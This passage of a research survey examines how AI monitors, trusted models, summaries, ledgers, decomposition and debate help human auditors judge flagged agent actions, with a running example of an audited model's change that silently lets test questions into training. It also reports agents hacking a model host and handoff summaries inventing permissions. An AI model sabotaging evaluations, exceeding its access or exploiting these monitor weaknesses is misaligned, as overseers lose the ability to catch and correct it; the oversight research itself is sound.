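| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.583 → 0.603 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
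| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.125 → 0.155 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.135 → 0.160 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
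| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.678 → 0.710 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

Source-linked evidence raised every model's localization score, by between 0.05 and 0.23, but change correctness rose by at most 0.045. The links therefore helped models point to the right lines much more than they helped them explain what the lines did. This may be useful to an auditor who can read code but has too much of it to review, since seeing the right ten lines solves most of that problem, though it helps less if the auditor needs the code explained.

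Sun and colleagues traced where the source-linked version had failed for three of the models. By one grader's count, Kimi K3 failed to identify or fully report 258 of the 484 deleted requirements. In about three quarters of those failures, the model had the relevant code in front of it but did not draw the right conclusion. The same was true of every failure they examined in FeedbackTrace, for all three models. Better search can fix only the failures where the model did not have the relevant code in front of it.

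The monitor did worse on longer sessions. Sun and colleagues sorted the FeedbackTrace sessions by length and counted how often the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence. Working from the raw record, the three models averaged 67% on the shortest third of sessions and 42% on the longest third, where the median length was about 86,000 tokens.

Every example in the main test contained a decision worth reporting, but Sun and colleagues also gave the three models a mixture in which only half did. The share of those examples that a model flags corresponds to its catch rate, and the share it flags of the rest corresponds to its false rejection rate. On SilentSwap, GLM-5.3 flagged 72% of the examples with such a decision and 24% of those without when it worked from raw material, and 76% and 12% when it worked from source-linked evidence. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that an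 example contains such a decision by about three with raw material and about six with source-linked evidence. On FeedbackTrace, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84% even with source-linked evidence, so its flags carried almost no information.

These figures probably understate what the models can do, because all eight ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to low. But the main SilentSwap test was easier than an audit in one respect, because the monitor's instructions gave the exact number of changes, five. The trusted model reading the pipeline change is not told whether there is anything to find.

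### Records that nobody can read in full

Some records are too long for investigators to read in full, even over several days. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent a small team to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. If all three investigators had read for ten hours on each of the six days, dividing the messages between them, they would have had about nine seconds per message.

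Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, cite METR's investigation as an example of using language models, with purpose-written rubrics, to help people analyse such records. They warn that this approach leaves the analyst many choices, such as which model to use, how to word the rubric and whether to judge single steps or longer stretches. Different reasonable choices can lead to different findings. Transect, a software package from the UK's AI Security Institute, is meant to make those choices visible and link each statement about a run to the place in the record that supports it.

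The software first reads the record of a run and numbers each of the agent's outputs, so that everything else can refer to the same timeline. The user then selects which attempt at the task to analyse, and two kinds of scanner process the record. Structural scanners copy out recorded facts, such as how many tokens the agent used or when a person sent it a message, without calling a language model. Judged scanners use a language model to label what the agent was doing at each point, using categories that the user has defined. The software stores the results in tables and produces a report in which a reader can click from a label to the original text.

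Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated it on a research project about detecting data unlike a model's training data, which Kirgis and colleagues had set for an AI agent. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, generated almost 13 million tokens. It handed parts of the work to sub-agents 79 times, and they produced 89% of the tokens. The report shows a long opening stretch of permissions and set-up, then building and testing, then a long stretch of writing and self-review. Writing and self-review took up about three quarters of the tokens used for new work.

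The scanner labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. A summary of what the agent did would probably not have mentioned this. It showed up here because the list of categories included an activity that a good research project should contain. A list of expected steps could help a trusted model notice gaps in the pipeline change in the same way. But Pilditch and colleagues call a missing label weak evidence that the behaviour was missing. Each output received only one main label, so the scanner may have overlooked hypotheses that the agent formed while doing something else.

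Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each output five times, and all five labels for the type of research activity matched in 81.7% of cases. Pilditch and colleagues stress that this agreement does not show that the labels are correct, and that checking them would take independent labels from human experts. The agent was also Claude Opus 4.7, so the labels have the weaknesses of any review by a copy.

Some of the software's default settings matter for an audit. It labels each sub-agent by its instructions from the main agent, so a sub-agent that was asked for a literature survey but spent its time fixing code would still be labelled as doing a survey. When labelling the main agent's work, the built-in scanner reads at most 300 characters of each message, so it can miss a decisive detail that comes later. If the user doesn't choose an attempt, the software picks the earliest successful one, although an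 auditor may learn more from a failure. Users can change all three settings, which matter most to someone who reads the report without knowing how it was made.

The links to the original text are the most useful feature for an auditor, because they make individual statements quick to check. In the demonstration, a reader could see that a sub-agent was told to fix nine presentation problems and then opened a review of the draft paper. The file-access record could not show whether it fixed them, so the reader would have to check the later edits. But an auditor cannot use the links to find what the report omitted, and the case study did not measure whether reviewers reached better verdicts with the report than without it.

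### Summaries that agents write for themselves

Long records often already contain summaries. When an agent runs out of room for its history, it writes a handoff summary, the software drops most of the history, and the agent continues from the summary. These summaries differ from an audit summary because the agent under review wrote them for its own use. Their error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an independent model would make similar mistakes.

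*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) measured how often summaries contain permissions or restrictions that the record does not support. The tasks were artificial office and coding jobs, each with a hidden list of what the agent was allowed to do. Simple rules flagged suspicious summaries, and two AI readers checked those against the list. The tests on new examples used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The readers confirmed unsupported restrictions in 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's, and unsupported permissions in 0.1% and 1.3% respectively. In one case, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary recorded only that he had approved it with a condition.

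The true rates may be higher. The AI readers never saw summaries that the rules had missed, and when Chu judged 60 of the items by hand, 12 contained unsupported statements that the AI readers had not confirmed. To test whether the false statements affected what the agent did, Chu restarted it from the same point with the statement replaced by neutral filler. For false permissions, this cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. However, Chu pooled those runs only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. For false restrictions, the test planned in advance found no significant effect.

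A summary can add false facts as well as drop true ones, and whoever continues the work from it may act on the false ones. In an audit, the main risk is probably that the trusted model treats the audited model's notes as part of the record and repeats an unverified claim from them as fact, such as "the data team approved the shorter list". The trusted model should look for evidence of the approval and, if it finds none, report the approval as the audited model's claim.

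### Ledgers written before anyone knows the question

An auditor may think of a question after the summary has been written. Nagarajan and colleagues tested a system for this situation. A writer model reads the record of an agent's run once and writes a ledger, a short factual account of the agent's actions that contains no verdict. Later, a reader model uses the ledger, without seeing the original record, to judge whether the agent broke a rule that the writer never saw, such as "do not send email to anyone the user did not mention".

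Nagarajan and colleagues used 900 runs from three existing benchmarks. The writer and reader were both the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. A script used the tool records to determine whether each run had broken each rule. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the reader gives a run that broke the rule a higher suspicion score than one that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect reader would score 1.

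A ledger written as continuous prose did at least as well as the full record in all eight comparisons, and significantly better in four. The gain was clearest for rules that combine several facts, in runs from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, where a small model's AUC was 0.777 with the ledger and 0.706 with the full record. A larger model, with 31 billion parameters, reached 0.713 with the full record. With thresholds set to keep the false rejection rate at or below 10%, the small model's catch rate was 60% with the ledger and 6% with the full record, while the larger model's was 45% with the full record.

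The small model seems to have done better with the ledger than with the full log because it struggled to find the relevant facts in long records. When it first had to list the relevant actions, it did about as well as the ledger reader. Adding the full log back to the ledger lowered accuracy on some sets of rules. Long records are even harder for a human auditor. The median SHADE-Arena record is 27,800 tokens long and takes nearly an hour and a half to read, whereas a ledger of the target length takes three or four minutes.

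The same model kept more detail in its ledgers when it wrote them in prose than when it used fixed sections. Nagarajan and colleagues checked 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. The prose ledgers kept that detail together with the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for the ledgers with fixed sections. The fixed sections encouraged the model to group similar actions and drop the particulars.

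Ledgers did worse than full records where the evidence lay in long file contents and command outputs. On a set of computer-use tasks, the AUC fell from 0.896 with full records to 0.770 with ledgers. Ledgers also did worse on rules about what a message said, such as a ban on sharing private information. In one benchmark where users could also act through tools, the ledgers often did not record who had done what, and readers blamed the agent for the user's actions.

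The pipeline change is one of these harder cases. The main comparisons used rules about facts stated outright in the tool records, such as a recipient's address. A ledger could truthfully record that the agent had replaced one exclusion list with another, but it would include the missing test questions only if the writer compared the two lists and thought the difference worth recording. Nagarajan and colleagues also did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledger.

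### Comparing verdicts

To test whether summaries are faithful, researchers could collect flagged actions whose correct verdicts are known, some bad and some acceptable, and have the trusted model summarise each one. One group of auditors would judge each action from its summary in ten minutes, while another would judge it from the full record, with as much time as a competent reading takes. The summaries are faithful to the extent that the two groups reach the same verdicts.

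The share of matching verdicts would be misleading on its own. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are bad and the full-record group judges all 100 correctly. If the summaries led the other group to approve everything, its verdicts would still match in 90 cases. The test should report each group's catch rate and false rejection rate. It also needs many bad actions, because even if auditors with summaries caught all 30 out of 30, their true miss rate could still be about 10%.

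Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. The first would judge from the audited model's own description. If its error rates match those of the group given the trusted model's summary, the summary has added nothing. The second would have ten minutes with the full record, to show whether the summary works better than skimming. Where the summary and full-record groups disagree, researchers could look for the fact that changed the verdict. The trusted model failed if its summary omitted or distorted that fact. Otherwise, the auditor either overlooked the fact or relied too heavily on the summary and accepted a reassuring conclusion that did not fit the fact.

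Like any experiment on human error, the test needs a correct verdict for comparison. It therefore works only when someone, if necessary a specialist, can read the full action and judge it competently.

Nagarajan and colleagues ran the closest experiment, but they used a model in place of the auditor and simple rules instead of an open-ended judgement. *trajectory-judge* (2026) sets up a related comparison for customer-support agents. A model judges each case either from the goal and the final answer alone or from every step the agent took. A right answer reached the wrong way counts as a fault, which a judge that sees only the goal and the answer can hardly detect.

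None of the studies described here ran the test with human auditors. The nearest is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which people looked for errors in agents' work. Participants missed small errors with large effects when the display listed the agent's steps with summaries between them. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. So if researchers only ask auditors whether a summary helped, the auditors could say yes even though their verdicts are no more accurate.

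## Can the action be divided into parts that a person can judge?

Decomposition divides the auditor's judgement into smaller questions while keeping all the material, whereas a summary saves time by leaving some of it out. To decide whether a 3,000-line change is acceptable, the auditor asks many questions, each about a few lines or a single fact, and combines the answers into a verdict. A person or a trusted model might answer every small question correctly even though neither could judge the whole change.

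The main proposals date from 2018, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were looking for ways to train AI models on tasks too hard for people to evaluate. An auditor is judging finished work rather than training a model, so only part of each proposal applies.

### Splitting a question and recombining the answers

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called iterated amplification. A person with a hard question asks several copies of an AI model smaller questions, one after another, and uses their answers to answer the original question. The developer then trains the model to predict the answers that the person and the copies reach together. This makes the model slightly better, so the person has better help when the process is repeated.

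One example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. Waiting to see how each system turns out would take ten years. A person could instead ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question divides into construction, maintenance and disruption, and construction cost divides again into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. The person still has to weigh a cheaper system against a better service, which is a value judgement.

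An auditor could treat the pipeline change in the same way:

| Smaller question | How to answer it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is training 12 per cent faster? | Time the old and new versions | Yes |
| Does the new exclusion list contain every entry in the old one? | Compare the two lists | No, 400 entries are missing |
| What are the missing entries? | The trusted model reads all 400 and the auditor looks at ten | Test questions |
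| Does any other step remove test questions? | The trusted model searches the code | No |

The auditor combines these answers and rejects the change, because faster training is no use if the test scores become meaningless. Nobody had to read all 3,000 lines. Christiano and colleagues designed the method for long documents, so the person looks at small parts as needed and keeps dividing until each question depends on isolated facts. But in this example, someone had to think of comparing the two lists. An auditor who asked only about speed and test results would have received true answers and approved the change.

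Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five artificial puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. Models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. But a fixed program divided the puzzles into parts, and they state that the experiments don't show whether people can divide real tasks. Training also has a lower standard to meet than an audit. A model can still learn from ten copies working together if they do only 10% better than one, but an auditor needs the verdict on this particular change to be right.

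*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) applies a similar idea to evaluation. In recursive reward modelling, a developer trains simple assistants from human feedback and uses them to help people evaluate a more capable agent, which can then help them evaluate the next one. If the agent writes novels, the assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. If it writes research papers, they might check that the experiments were done correctly, the results are new and the text reports them accurately.

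Leike and colleagues argue that assessing research is often much easier than doing it, and point out that peer reviewers routinely assess research. But disagreements between NeurIPS committees show that these assessments can be unreliable.

### What has to be true of the parts

Judging an action in parts gives the right verdict if each part is easier to judge than the whole, the parts cover everything that matters, and sound parts make a sound whole. Leike and colleagues state the first condition as a requirement that the assistant's task be simpler, and in a narrower domain, than the task of the agent being evaluated. Cutting the pipeline change into blocks of 15 lines would not necessarily meet this condition, because a block that changes a weighting formula is short but may take as much specialist knowledge to judge as the full change.

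Leike and colleagues also say that the split "needs to be exhaustive", because a newly trained agent may make any unevaluated aspect worse. They suggest having one agent propose a split and another look for missing aspects. It is easy to assign every line of code to some part, but a list of parts based on the code will miss a check that the audited model failed to add, just as a summary would. A list based on the pipeline's purpose might include that check.

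Even with a complete list of parts, mistakes in judging them can make the overall verdict wrong. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next, but simple arithmetic shows that they can do so quickly.

### Two hundred parts

Suppose the pipeline change has 200 parts of 15 lines each, and exactly one part is bad. Suppose also that the auditor rejects the bad part in 80% of such changes and wrongly rejects 2% of sound parts. Both rates are better than those of most reviewers in the experiments on human error.

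Now suppose that all 200 parts are sound. If the errors are independent, the chance that the auditor approves every part is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. A sound change therefore draws at least one false alarm about 98% of the time, and four on average.

If one rejected part is enough to block the change, the auditor will reject 98.2% of sound changes and 99.6% of bad ones. The second figure is higher than 80% because the auditor often rejects a bad change over a part that was fine. A rejection multiplies the odds that a change is bad by only 1.01. If 10% of flagged changes are bad, a rejection raises the probability to 10.1%, so the auditor learns almost nothing about the whole change from judging its 200 parts.

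To keep the false rejection rate for whole changes at 10%, the auditor could wrongly reject only about one sound part in 1,900. Few people are that accurate, but a second reviewer could check just the parts that the first one rejected, usually four or five. If both reviewers have the same error rates and make independent mistakes, and a change is blocked only when both reject the same part, they will reject about 67% of bad changes and 8% of sound ones. A rejection then multiplies the odds that the change is bad by almost nine. The gain will be smaller in practice because a part that confuses one reviewer will often confuse the other.

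Errors may also cluster within one review. If an unfamiliar library makes every part that uses it look wrong, the false alarms will be concentrated in fewer changes, and fewer than 98% of sound changes will get at least one. Missed flaws can cluster by type, so an 80% catch rate may be an average of nearly 100% for some kinds of flaw and nearly zero for others.

Dividing an action into parts doesn't by itself shorten the review. If there are 200 parts, a reviewer with ten minutes can spend only three seconds on each, and spending ten minutes on each would take more than 33 hours. The trusted model would have to judge most of the parts, or many people would have to share them.

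### Harm in the combination

A change can be harmful even if each of its parts is acceptable on its own. Suppose part 40 of the pipeline change makes the loader convert each record to lower case before comparing it with the exclusion list, and part 160 replaces the list with a copy that keeps the original capital letters. A reviewer who saw only one of these parts would be right to approve it, but together they let through every test question that contains a capital letter.

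Checking every pair of parts would catch this, but 200 parts make 19,900 pairs. With a 2% false alarm rate, a sound change would produce about 400 false alarms. Checking pairs could also miss harms that involve three or more parts.

A better approach is to ask at least one question about the combined result, such as "Does the loader still exclude every test question?" In iterated amplification, the person who recombines the answers could ask this. To answer it, someone would have to look at both parts or test the complete loader. To think of such a question, the auditor has to know what the pipeline must achieve as well as what each part does.

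### Debate, or checking only one part

Debate offers a way to avoid judging every part. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI models take turns making short statements, and a human judges which model gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses. In an example about choosing a holiday, one model recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The model arguing for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate never lists everything that matters about the two places, because each model pursues the one line of argument it expects to win with.

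The same method can locate an error in a long calculation. Suppose a model states how many prime numbers there are up to a very large number, and how many there are up to half of it. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the opponent names that half. The model then divides that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

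With 200 parts, eight rounds of halving are enough to reach a single part. If the opponent always leads the auditor to the bad part, the auditor will reject 80% of bad changes. On a sound change, the auditor will see only one part and will wrongly reject the change 2% of the time. A rejection would then multiply the odds that the change is bad by 40. The 2% is too low, though, because an opponent rewarded for winning will choose whichever sound part looks most like a mistake.

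*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how debate could work for a pull request. The reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to a call to a library. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing model replies that the company runs a different version. A person can quickly look up the version without understanding the rest of the code. A reviewing model could also point to two parts of an action that conflict, so debate can uncover harms that arise only when parts are combined.

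Debate works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. They treat this as a question for experiments. Their mathematical result is that, if both models play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing agents chose the pixels. Later researchers have also tried debate with human judges.

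### When nobody can find the bad part

An honest opponent may know that something is wrong without being able to say where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They credit it to a 2020 post by Beth Barnes and report that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

In their example, a dishonest model claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. The model divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. At least one of those claims is false. The opponent can use the Miller–Rabin test to show quickly that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. No known method can find them in a practical amount of time, and widely used encryption depends on this. The opponent therefore has to guess which range to challenge, then guess again when the dishonest model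 divides that range.

With a small number such as 8,051, the opponent would soon find the factors 83 × 97 and win. With a large number, the opponent will almost always challenge a true claim and lose the debate, even though both models know that the original claim is false.

A judge could run the Miller–Rabin test too, so the debate is not really needed here. The method fails when there is no such shortcut and the judge has only the opponent's claim that something is wrong. Suppose the trusted model finds the new training run's scores suspiciously high but cannot find the cause among the 200 parts. If it challenges one part at random, it has a 1 in 200 chance of picking the bad one. An auditor who checks only that part will probably see sound code and approve the change.

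*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed an earlier remedy. The original theory assumed that the honest side could carry out an exponential number of steps, and the 2023 paper designed debates that the honest side can win with far fewer. The drawback, according to the 2026 paper, is that the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form people can check. For a pull request, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. An auditor with ten minutes could not read all of this, although a debate would require checking only part of it.

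### Making the author find the error

Prover-estimator debate changes who has to find the mistake. The prover is the model defending an answer, the estimator only states how likely each claim is to be true, and each loses the points that the other gains.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and then divides the claim into a few subclaims.
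3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and a fixed rule works out what it implies for the original claim. The prover gains points if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction of the bet, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
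4. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the two repeat the process with it for larger stakes.
5. In the last round, human judgement settles the bet.

In an ordinary debate, the opponent chooses which part to challenge and loses if that part is sound. Here the prover must show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong, which it cannot do reliably if neither model can locate the flaw.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% probability of being true, since exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. The prover will probably choose a true one, in which case the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1 and the prover gains little. If the prover repeats this, the error falls to at most 0.01.

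The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of claims because separate probabilities for each claim would be inconsistent with its near certainty that at least one is false. If ten independent claims are each 90% likely to be true, there is a 35% chance that all of them are true. The prover could exploit this inconsistency.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of the 2026 paper requires honest provers to meet a condition called stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that its conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related to one another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong for them to lose their majority, so ρ is 4. If each favourable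 study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%.

An argument that fails if any one of its 200 parts is bad is much less stable. If each part has a 0.5% chance of being bad, exactly one part could be bad every time, though not always the same one, and the conclusion would then always fail. Here ρ is 200.

Let d be the number of levels into which the prover divides the question. By the theorem, an honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every subclaim, has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, some estimator can limit the prover's average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error, so the prover loses points by giving wrong answers.

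Another result covers training that reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. For a chosen error level ε, the prover then answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided the assumptions fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem that three of the authors found and corrected.

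Only the honest prover's guarantee needs stability. If an argument is true but delicate, the prover may still lose, because the estimator can assign low probabilities to many subclaims. In an audit, this would be a false rejection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept such rejections for the sake of safety, and argue that people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend very precisely on many uncertain claims. For a pull request, they would have the author supply overlapping tests, so that the case for the code still holds if any single test is in doubt.

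Several features of the theorem limit its use to the auditor of the pipeline change:

- The estimator needs somewhat more computing effort than the prover and can call on the prover's own abilities. The guarantee does not cover a weaker trusted model in that role.
- The proof shows that a good estimator exists but does not provide a way to build one. The procedure in the proof needs the true answers at every step, so in practice training would have to find the estimator.
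- The estimator's cost grows steeply with the number of subclaims per claim. Two hundred parts would need several levels of division, and when every part must be sound, the method loses its advantage over challenging parts at random.
- Human judgement must be right in the last round.

The guarantee also applies to averages over many questions, whereas an auditor has one change to approve or reject. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines an argument that training by debate could make a research agent safe to use. The argument assumes that the agent is deployed where some errors are tolerable. The pipeline change might meet that condition if engineers can detect the contamination later and retrain the model, but an action that does irreversible damage would not.

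### Do better splits help people?

These theories assume that people judge small parts well, and the best direct evidence comes from programming. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether dividing a faulty program into clearer pieces helps people repair it. They recruited 30 programmers, 11 of them experts, who worked a total of 177 hours. For each of the 30 test problems, GPT-4 had written a program that failed at least one test.

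They measured the quality of a split by its assistive value, or AssistV. This is the area under a curve showing the share of tests the program passes over time as a person repairs it, so a split scores well if it leads quickly to a correct program. The researchers first recorded how people fared with different splits and asked them what had helped or hindered. They then gave language models five pairs of better and worse splits as examples, and the models criticised a proposed split, improved it and chose the best version.

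| Programmers | Fully repaired, original program | Fully repaired, learned split |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Non-experts with a good split did about as well as experts without one. They also took 12 minutes on average, instead of 40, to reach programs that passed 68% of the tests. The gains were largest on hard problems and minimal on easy ones. The learned splits beat those from a simple rule that turned every condition and loop into its own function, and those from a model that had not learned from people's experience.

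Some of the useful splits isolated special cases, so people could see that one was missing. Others made the program's overall logic clear. In one problem about opening and closing doors, the split produced a function that dealt with a single door. This showed people that the program treated each door separately, although the doors affected one another. So a good split can expose a mistake about how parts interact, although the lower-case example might suggest that it can't.

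When people compared two splits without trying the repair, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, given examples, picked it 78.1% of the time. A developer choosing a format for its auditors therefore has to measure how well they work with each one, rather than ask which looks clearest.

The task also differed from an audit. Every program was faulty, and the participants knew their job was to repair it, so the study did not measure how often people reject correct programs. Participants also had far longer than ten minutes, and non-experts took more than 40 minutes on the problems the researchers classed as hard. The split program was a rewrite of the original, and the researchers compared the two only by their outputs on tests. A rewrite of the pipeline change might pass the same tests and still differ on the records that matter, and the auditor would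 be approving code that nobody had read.

Wen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 judge whether GPT-4's programs were correct. On one set of problems, splitting the programs into parts raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 6.1% to 22.4%. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the weaker model still could not be left to judge the parts alone.

They had not tested problems in which most errors are subtle and misleading, and they named this as a limitation. In the later experiment on training for human approval, models wrote programs with such errors, but nobody split the programs into parts for the evaluators, so it is unclear how much that would have helped. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, and the errors that remain in their work may differ from those the 30 programmers repaired.

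### Disputed parts and overlapping evidence

Repairing a program has an agreed outcome, because the program either passes the tests or fails them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that decomposition will work as well on research without such an outcome. In their example, one small part of a safety assessment is to judge how relevant an experiment on a specially trained test model is to whether a different, more capable model is scheming. Experts may disagree even about a question this small, and if they give the experiment too much weight, any assessment that relies on it could be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

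They concede that a split is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but call it an open question how often this is true of safety research. The 2026 debate paper offers only a partial answer, suggesting that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. It leaves systematic errors in human judgement to future work. An auditor who reaches a disputed part can at least report how the verdict depends on it, so that a specialist only has to settle that question rather than review the whole change.

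Bowkis and colleagues also argue that existing methods have no good way to recombine correlated evidence. For example, ten papers might each report a result that is twice as likely if a model is safe as if it is not. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would make the odds 1,024 to 1 in favour of safety, a probability of about 99.9%. If all ten merely repeat the same evidence because they rest on the same assumption, the odds are 2 to 1, or about 67%. An auditor who treated these papers as independent would be far too confident, even if none of them contained an error.

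Reviewers may notice that two papers use the same technique, but other connections are harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. An agent could simplify the task by selecting a few key papers, but reviewers would then have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues instead suggest that an agent write a few new papers that capture the findings of the larger collection. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these alone, and its success would measure how much the new papers preserved. This proposal still needs testing.

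Prover-estimator debate deals with part of the correlation problem. The estimator gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims, so it can express that ten results are probably either all correct or all wrong, and stability limits the damage whatever the correlation. But the estimator considers only the few subclaims of one claim at a time, and there must already be a fixed rule for combining their answers. Working out that rule is much of the difficulty in a safety assessment.

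The same problem can arise in the pipeline change. Suppose all 200 parts pass tests that use the same small sample of records, and the sample contains no test questions. The 200 passes then provide no evidence about whether the loader still excludes test questions, however carefully the auditor checks each part.

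## Does a model's help make the human verdict more accurate?

Help from a trusted model can make auditors more accurate on average but less useful, because they catch fewer of the model's mistakes. Suppose the model judges 100 flagged actions and gets 80 right. An auditor working alone gets 60 of those 80 right, plus 10 of the 20 that the model got wrong, for a total of 70. An auditor who reads the model's verdicts first gets 76 of the 80 right but only 2 of the 20. That total is 78, which is still lower than the 80 the developer would get by using the model's verdicts alone.

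Someone who knows less than the model would do well to defer to it if only the number of right answers mattered. But the developer has the model's verdicts anyway. What the auditor can add is corrections, the cases in which the human verdict is right and the model's is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use measures that keep corrections separate from overall accuracy. For the invented example, they come out like this:

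| Measure | Auditor alone | Auditor with help |
|---|---|---|
| Human right and model wrong, share of all items ("opportunity") | 10% | 2% |
| Human wrong and model right, share of all items ("risk") | 20% | 4% |
| Human accuracy on the items the model got wrong | 50% | 10% |
| Human accuracy on all items | 70% | 78% |

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong verdict because the model gave it. It lowers human accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong, but this can be hard to see in overall accuracy, because deferring to the model gives the right verdict whenever the model is right.

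### Fewer corrections with help

Shi and colleagues assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets, choosing tasks on which both people and AI models make mistakes. Some were about whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or whether an agent's record looked suspicious. Others tested reasoning or knowledge of facts and cultures. On Prolific, a website for paid research participants, the researchers recruited 416 people, who gave 35,613 answers. Three people answered each question without AI help, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another. The most common answer in each group counted as the group's answer.

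Committees without help were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%. Human errors were also less correlated with model errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.60).

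Some of the gap between 65.3% and 78.0% is probably luck rather than human insight. On questions with two possible answers, a coin flip would be right on about half of Sonnet's errors, so someone who always picked the right answer when either Sonnet or the coin had it would score about 83%. Random human mistakes also lower the correlation between human and model errors. Luck cannot explain the whole gap, because many of the questions had more than two possible answers, and a guess on those would rarely be right. But human corrections are of little use unless the developer has some way to recognise them.

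Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, called Top-N assistance, the rater saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence levels, so that raters would not simply pick the one it ranked highest.

The other kind, iterative subtask delegation, used Gemini and resembles splitting an audit into smaller questions. Gemini wrote out the overall aim, divided the task into subtasks and answered each one several times. If its answers to a subtask mostly agreed, the rater saw the most common answer already filled in and could edit it. The rater answered the remaining subtasks, and Gemini either divided unresolved parts further or drafted a final answer for the rater to review.

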